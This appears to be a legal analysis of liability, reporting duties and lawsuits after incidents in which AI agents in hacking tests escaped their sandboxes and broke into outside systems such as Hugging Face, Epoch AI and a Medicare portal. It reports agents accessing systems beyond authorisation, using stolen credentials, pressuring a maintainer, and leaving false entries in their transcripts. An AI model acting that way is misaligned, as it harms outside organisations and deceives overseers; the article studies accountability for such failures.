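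Victims can also sue under the Act, usually if they lost at least $5,000 within a year. The cost of investigating and repairing a breach counts toward that amount. They have to prove the same violation, including the intent. Congress expressly ruled out claims under the Act for negligently designed software.

### *United States v. Morris*

The best-known precedent involves an experiment that got out of control. In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer across the internet. According to the appeal court's opinion, he wanted to demonstrate weaknesses in network security and designed the program to use little of each computer's capacity.

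To keep copies from piling up, Morris had the program check whether each computer was already running one. An administrator could have stopped the program by faking a yes, so Morris had it ignore that answer one time in seven. He badly underestimated how often the copies would run this check, and computers at universities, military sites and medical research centres slowed down or crashed. He and a friend sent out instructions for stopping the program, but the network was so clogged that the instructions arrived too late.

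At the time, the law applied to anyone who intentionally accessed certain computers without authorisation and caused a loss of at least $1,000. Morris argued that prosecutors also had to prove he intended the loss. In 1991 the court held that "intentionally" applied only to the access. His sentence of three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050 stood.

The comparison with AI agents holds for everything that happens after an intentional intrusion. An operator who deliberately sends an agent into a stranger's computer has no defence in saying that it was research, or that the agent did more damage than anyone expected. But the comparison fails for the intrusion itself, because Morris wrote his program to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI told its agents to attack practice targets. The opinion also quotes Congress's reason for requiring intent, which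 was to concentrate on people who clearly meant to enter somebody else's files.

A prosecutor would have a better case against an operator who knew that agents were attacking an outsider and left them connected. After 20 October, Trajectory Labs knew that its agents had attacked Epoch AI's live website, but the agents were still online three days later. A prosecutor could argue that the company was by then practically certain of another attempt. A defence lawyer would reply that the Act requires intention and that the company had been trying to block the agents.

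### The British law on computer misuse

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 leads to a similar result. The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes in *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) that the basic offence requires a person to intend to secure unauthorised access, and that no one appears to have intended this here. The firm says the Act may not cover someone who negligently or recklessly releases a system that can cause real harm.

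Other offences in the Act cover people who are reckless about causing damage, but only if they know that what they are doing is unauthorised. A laboratory that carelessly let an agent escape might therefore commit no offence under the Act, whatever damage the agent caused.

Parliament could make negligent release a crime, which would give laboratories a strong reason to check their networks. Such a law could also discourage them from testing dangerous models or from admitting that a test went wrong. A narrower offence of reckless release would avoid much of this problem, because it would cover an operator who restarts agents knowing they are likely to attack outsiders, but not one who overlooks a setting. In the meantime, British victims can sue for negligence.

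### A negligence claim, step by step

If Hugging Face sued OpenAI for negligence in California, it would have to prove that OpenAI owed it a duty of care and breached that duty, that the breach caused harm, and that the law compensates for that kind of harm.

Duty is probably the easiest step. California's general rule is that everyone must take ordinary care not to injure others, and it applies even without a contract between the two companies. Courts make exceptions for policy reasons, giving great weight to whether the harm was foreseeable. Mishcon de Reya predicts that the next organisation in OpenAI's position will find it harder to claim that the consequences were unforeseeable. That prediction would apply to Trajectory Labs, whose test took place three months after OpenAI's disclosure.

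To prove breach, Hugging Face could rely on OpenAI's decision on 27 June to let the test continue and its restart of the test on 7 July. OpenAI would answer that nobody knew about the flaw the agents used, but a jury could still find both careless. Hugging Face would not have to prove that any one employee understood the whole danger.

Causation depends on which precaution Hugging Face says OpenAI failed to take. Hugging Face has a strong argument if it says OpenAI should have kept its hacking tests shut down after 5 July, because the agents that attacked on 11 July would not have been running. Its argument would be much weaker if it blamed OpenAI for repairing the earlier flaw too late, because the agents used a different flaw. OpenAI could hardly argue that a break-in was too remote a consequence of running hacking agents carelessly.

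The most doubtful step in a negligence claim is showing a loss that courts will compensate. Courts are reluctant to compensate purely financial losses when there is no injury or property damage. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court denied compensation to local businesses that lost customers when a gas leak emptied the neighbourhood. Hugging Face would say that agents had tampered with its servers, which are its property. OpenAI would say that copied code and extra staff hours are only financial losses. This may be OpenAI's best defence, and it does not depend on whether the company was careful.

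Other outsiders would have different difficulties:

| Possible claimant | Strong point | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | OpenAI's staff let the test go on after a correct alert | Much of the loss may be purely financial |
| The company whose database Claude reached | A simple check would have revealed the open connection | It may have lost very little |
| The security company that ran Claude's malicious package | Claude used its credentials to get further into its systems | A jury may ask why it ran a stranger's package |
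| The maintainer whom the UK institute's agent pressured | The test didn't need agents that could send messages | The maintainer refused the code and lost only time |
| Epoch AI, for the attack of 20 October | Nobody had asked its permission | The agents spent much of their effort on a decoy |

The maintainer's weak position is a shortcoming of negligence law as a safeguard. An agent that wastes an hour for each of a thousand strangers does real harm, but none of them has a claim worth bringing.

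### Dividing the fault

Several parties may share the blame for one incident. If an agent causes a compensable loss of $1 million, for example, a jury might assign 60 per cent of the fault to the laboratory, 25 per cent to the contractor that built the test environment, 5 per cent to a software supplier and 10 per cent to the victim, who had left a credential exposed.

In California, the victim bears its own share of the loss and recovers $900,000. For financial losses, each of the three defendants is liable for that whole amount. The victim can collect all of it from the laboratory, which can then seek $250,000 from the contractor and $50,000 from the supplier. If the contractor has no money, the laboratory also bears most of the contractor's share. This rule is good for outsiders because they don't need to find out which company misunderstood the other before they get paid.

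In the Anthropic cases, a jury might well assign Irregular the larger share of fault, because it built the environment and chose the fictional company's name. Anthropic would still bear some fault for telling its models, without checking, that they were offline. A contract between the two could change who finally pays, but it could not reduce what the affected organisations recover.

The supplier would probably bear little or none of the liability. JFrog, which made the package software OpenAI used, would be negligent only if a reasonable developer would have found the flaw. JFrog could also argue that it had sold a service for delivering packages, and that OpenAI chose to make that service part of the barrier around hacking agents.

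Hugging Face's share of the fault is harder to guess. A jury might reduce its compensation because its users had exposed some of the credentials and its own systems had flaws. But while companies have to defend themselves against ordinary criminals, it seems harsh to blame one for being unprepared for hundreds of cooperating agents.

### AB 316 and the autonomy defence

Since 1 January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in defence that the system "autonomously caused the harm" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026).

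This does not make the developer liable for everything its AI does. The victim still has to prove each element of the claim, and the defendant can argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that something else caused it, or that another company was at fault. OpenAI could not avoid liability by blaming the agents, but it could argue that no reasonable laboratory would have expected the harm. Courts will have to separate these two arguments, and the second weakens with each incident that a laboratory makes public.

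The law also doesn't help much when a claim depends on what somebody knew. On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. The suit relies partly on California's hacking law, which covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer or causes such access. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reports that LASST attributes knowledge to the agents themselves and also alleges that OpenAI employees or officers caused the access with actual knowledge or "in willful blindness".

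The allegation about what people at OpenAI knew is the more promising one, because a court would not have to decide whether software can legally know something. AB 316 removes a defence, but LASST still needs evidence that someone at OpenAI knew or avoided finding out. That evidence would be in staff messages from late May to July, which LASST could request if the case reaches discovery.

### Why OpenAI may not have had to report the breach in California

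California's SB 53, which also took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, this duty covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. The law defines catastrophic harm as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and nobody has suggested that the Hugging Face breach came close to that level.

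KQED adds that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion in the statute seems narrower than that. The law also treats an incident as reportable if a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The exclusion is part of this category and covers evaluations designed to elicit such deception. OpenAI's test was instead designed to elicit hacking, and the outside investigators found false entries in some of the agents' transcripts. California could therefore argue that the incident was reportable, though it would have to prove the greater risk of catastrophe.

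SB 53 applies to models that a company uses only internally, but mainly through documentation requirements. Large developers have to publish a safety framework that covers catastrophic risks from internal use, send the state summaries of their assessments of those risks, and follow that framework. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation.

Reporting an incident to the state also doesn't make it public. KQED contrasts this with California's rule that hacked companies must reveal data breaches. In a case like this one, the victim may therefore have a clearer duty to disclose the incident than the company whose agents broke in. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still considers the law strong but the work isn't finished.

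### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, which gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, takes effect on 1 January 2027, too late to cover the incidents of 2026. Under the bill that legislators first passed in 2025, a model's autonomous behaviour that nobody had requested counted as an incident if it demonstrated an increased risk of critical harm. The Hugging Face breach might well have met that test. Later amendments brought the law much closer to California's wording, so a similar breach in 2027 may fall outside it too.

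The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, protect their models and report serious incidents without undue delay. But it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. That exemption is harder to use for the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI described one of the two models involved as pre-release but not the other, GPT-5.6 Sol.

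A second obstacle is that a break-in may not count as a serious incident under the Act, which defines one by its results, such as death, disrupted infrastructure or serious harm to property. A code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, goes further. It requires signatories to manage risk throughout a model's life, including its development, and to make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks, within five days.

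| | Does it cover internal tests? | What has to be reported? | Deadline | Did it cover the Hugging Face breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Partly | Death, injury, catastrophic harm or certain deception | 15 days | Probably not |
| New York's RAISE Act | Probably much as in California | Incidents defined much as in California | 72 hours | No, not yet in force |
| EU AI Act and its code | Disputed before release | Serious harm; the code adds cybersecurity breaches | 5 days for such a breach, under the code | Arguably |

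None of these three deadlines requires a laboratory to warn the organisation its agent has attacked. OpenAI took about a month to tell the Australian government about the Medicare portal, and a prompt report to an office in Sacramento or Brussels would not necessarily have reached the government any sooner.

### What regulators and parliaments have done

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. NDTV Profit's *US FTC Launches Sweeping Probe Into OpenAI, Anthropic, Other AI Labs* reports that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach.

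On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for information, each over 50 pages long. Twelve days later it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). By early November the FTC had announced no formal action against either company. It would have to connect these incidents to consumers, which is easier if a company misled customers about safety than if its agent broke into another business.

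Infobae also reports that a federal task force, which the FTC's chairman helps lead, has ordered all AI companies to report security incidents immediately. The order is broader than the state laws, but it is not a statute, and it is unclear what would happen to a company that ignored it.

A Senate inquiry into the Hugging Face breach also began in September. Senators can expose evidence and write new laws, but they can't compensate a victim. The European Commission can require a provider to hand over information about a model and, since August 2026, can fine it. A request for information does not mean the Commission has found a violation.

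OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to an Australian parliamentary committee on 6 October. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he said the company had wanted more facts before contacting those affected, but had learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information". He also agreed that the Medicare breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not emailed the agency.

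The government was then considering whether the breach had violated Australian law and whether to make reporting compulsory. OpenAI said it would welcome compulsory reporting. Documents tabled on 23 November suggest that a reporting duty should also specify who must receive the report. OpenAI had written to a public tip-off inbox, where staff found the message almost 36 hours later. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) says the news took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator. The government now plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

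### The lawsuits against OpenAI

LASST wants a court order that would bar OpenAI and its agents from accessing other people's computers without authorisation, according to *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026). LASST does not seek damages, and Hugging Face is not a party to the case. OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit".

LASST must first show that it may sue, because California's unfair competition law requires a private claimant to have lost money or property. The group says it had to divert staff and money to educating regulators and the public about the hack. This argument has some support, because in 2023 the California Supreme Court held that a doctors' association could rely on staff time it had spent countering an insurer's policy to meet this requirement. But OpenAI can answer that explaining the dangers of technology is LASST's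 normal work.

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, doesn't have this problem because he can sue on the public's behalf. He served a subpoena on OpenAI around the start of October. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) quotes his view that developers are legally responsible during testing as well as after release. On 16 November he sued the company for unfair competition and for public nuisance, which broadly means interfering with a right everyone shares.

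California says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The state also accuses the company of stonewalling the investigation and discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. NetNewsLedger's *California sues OpenAI over safeguards after AI agent hacked Hugging Face* (2026) cautions that the figure does not mean 80 confirmed attacks on outside organisations. OpenAI replies that the state has singled it out for a problem every major laboratory has found.

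Public nuisance is an ambitious theory for this case. Courts have traditionally applied it to things like blocked roads and polluted rivers, and OpenAI will probably say that a series of break-ins harmed particular organisations rather than the public. The state's better argument may be that nobody connected to the internet could know whether they would be the next target.

Reports differ on what money California is seeking from OpenAI. NPR mentions damages, while NetNewsLedger says the state wants OpenAI to give up profits from unlawful conduct. NetNewsLedger is more likely to be right about the unfair competition claim, because the law behind that claim does not provide for damages.

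Two days after California sued, Arizona's Attorney General announced a criminal investigation into OpenAI and other companies over what she called the apparent infiltration of banks by rogue agents. Reuters' *Arizona Investigates OpenAI, Other AI Firms Over Possible Rogue Agents* notes that the investigation may not lead to charges. Florida's Attorney General had gone further in September, asking a court to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing its technology.

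No judgment or settlement in the California cases had become public by late November. If either claimant wins, the court could change how OpenAI tests its agents, but Hugging Face would still have to bring its own claim to recover its losses from the breach.
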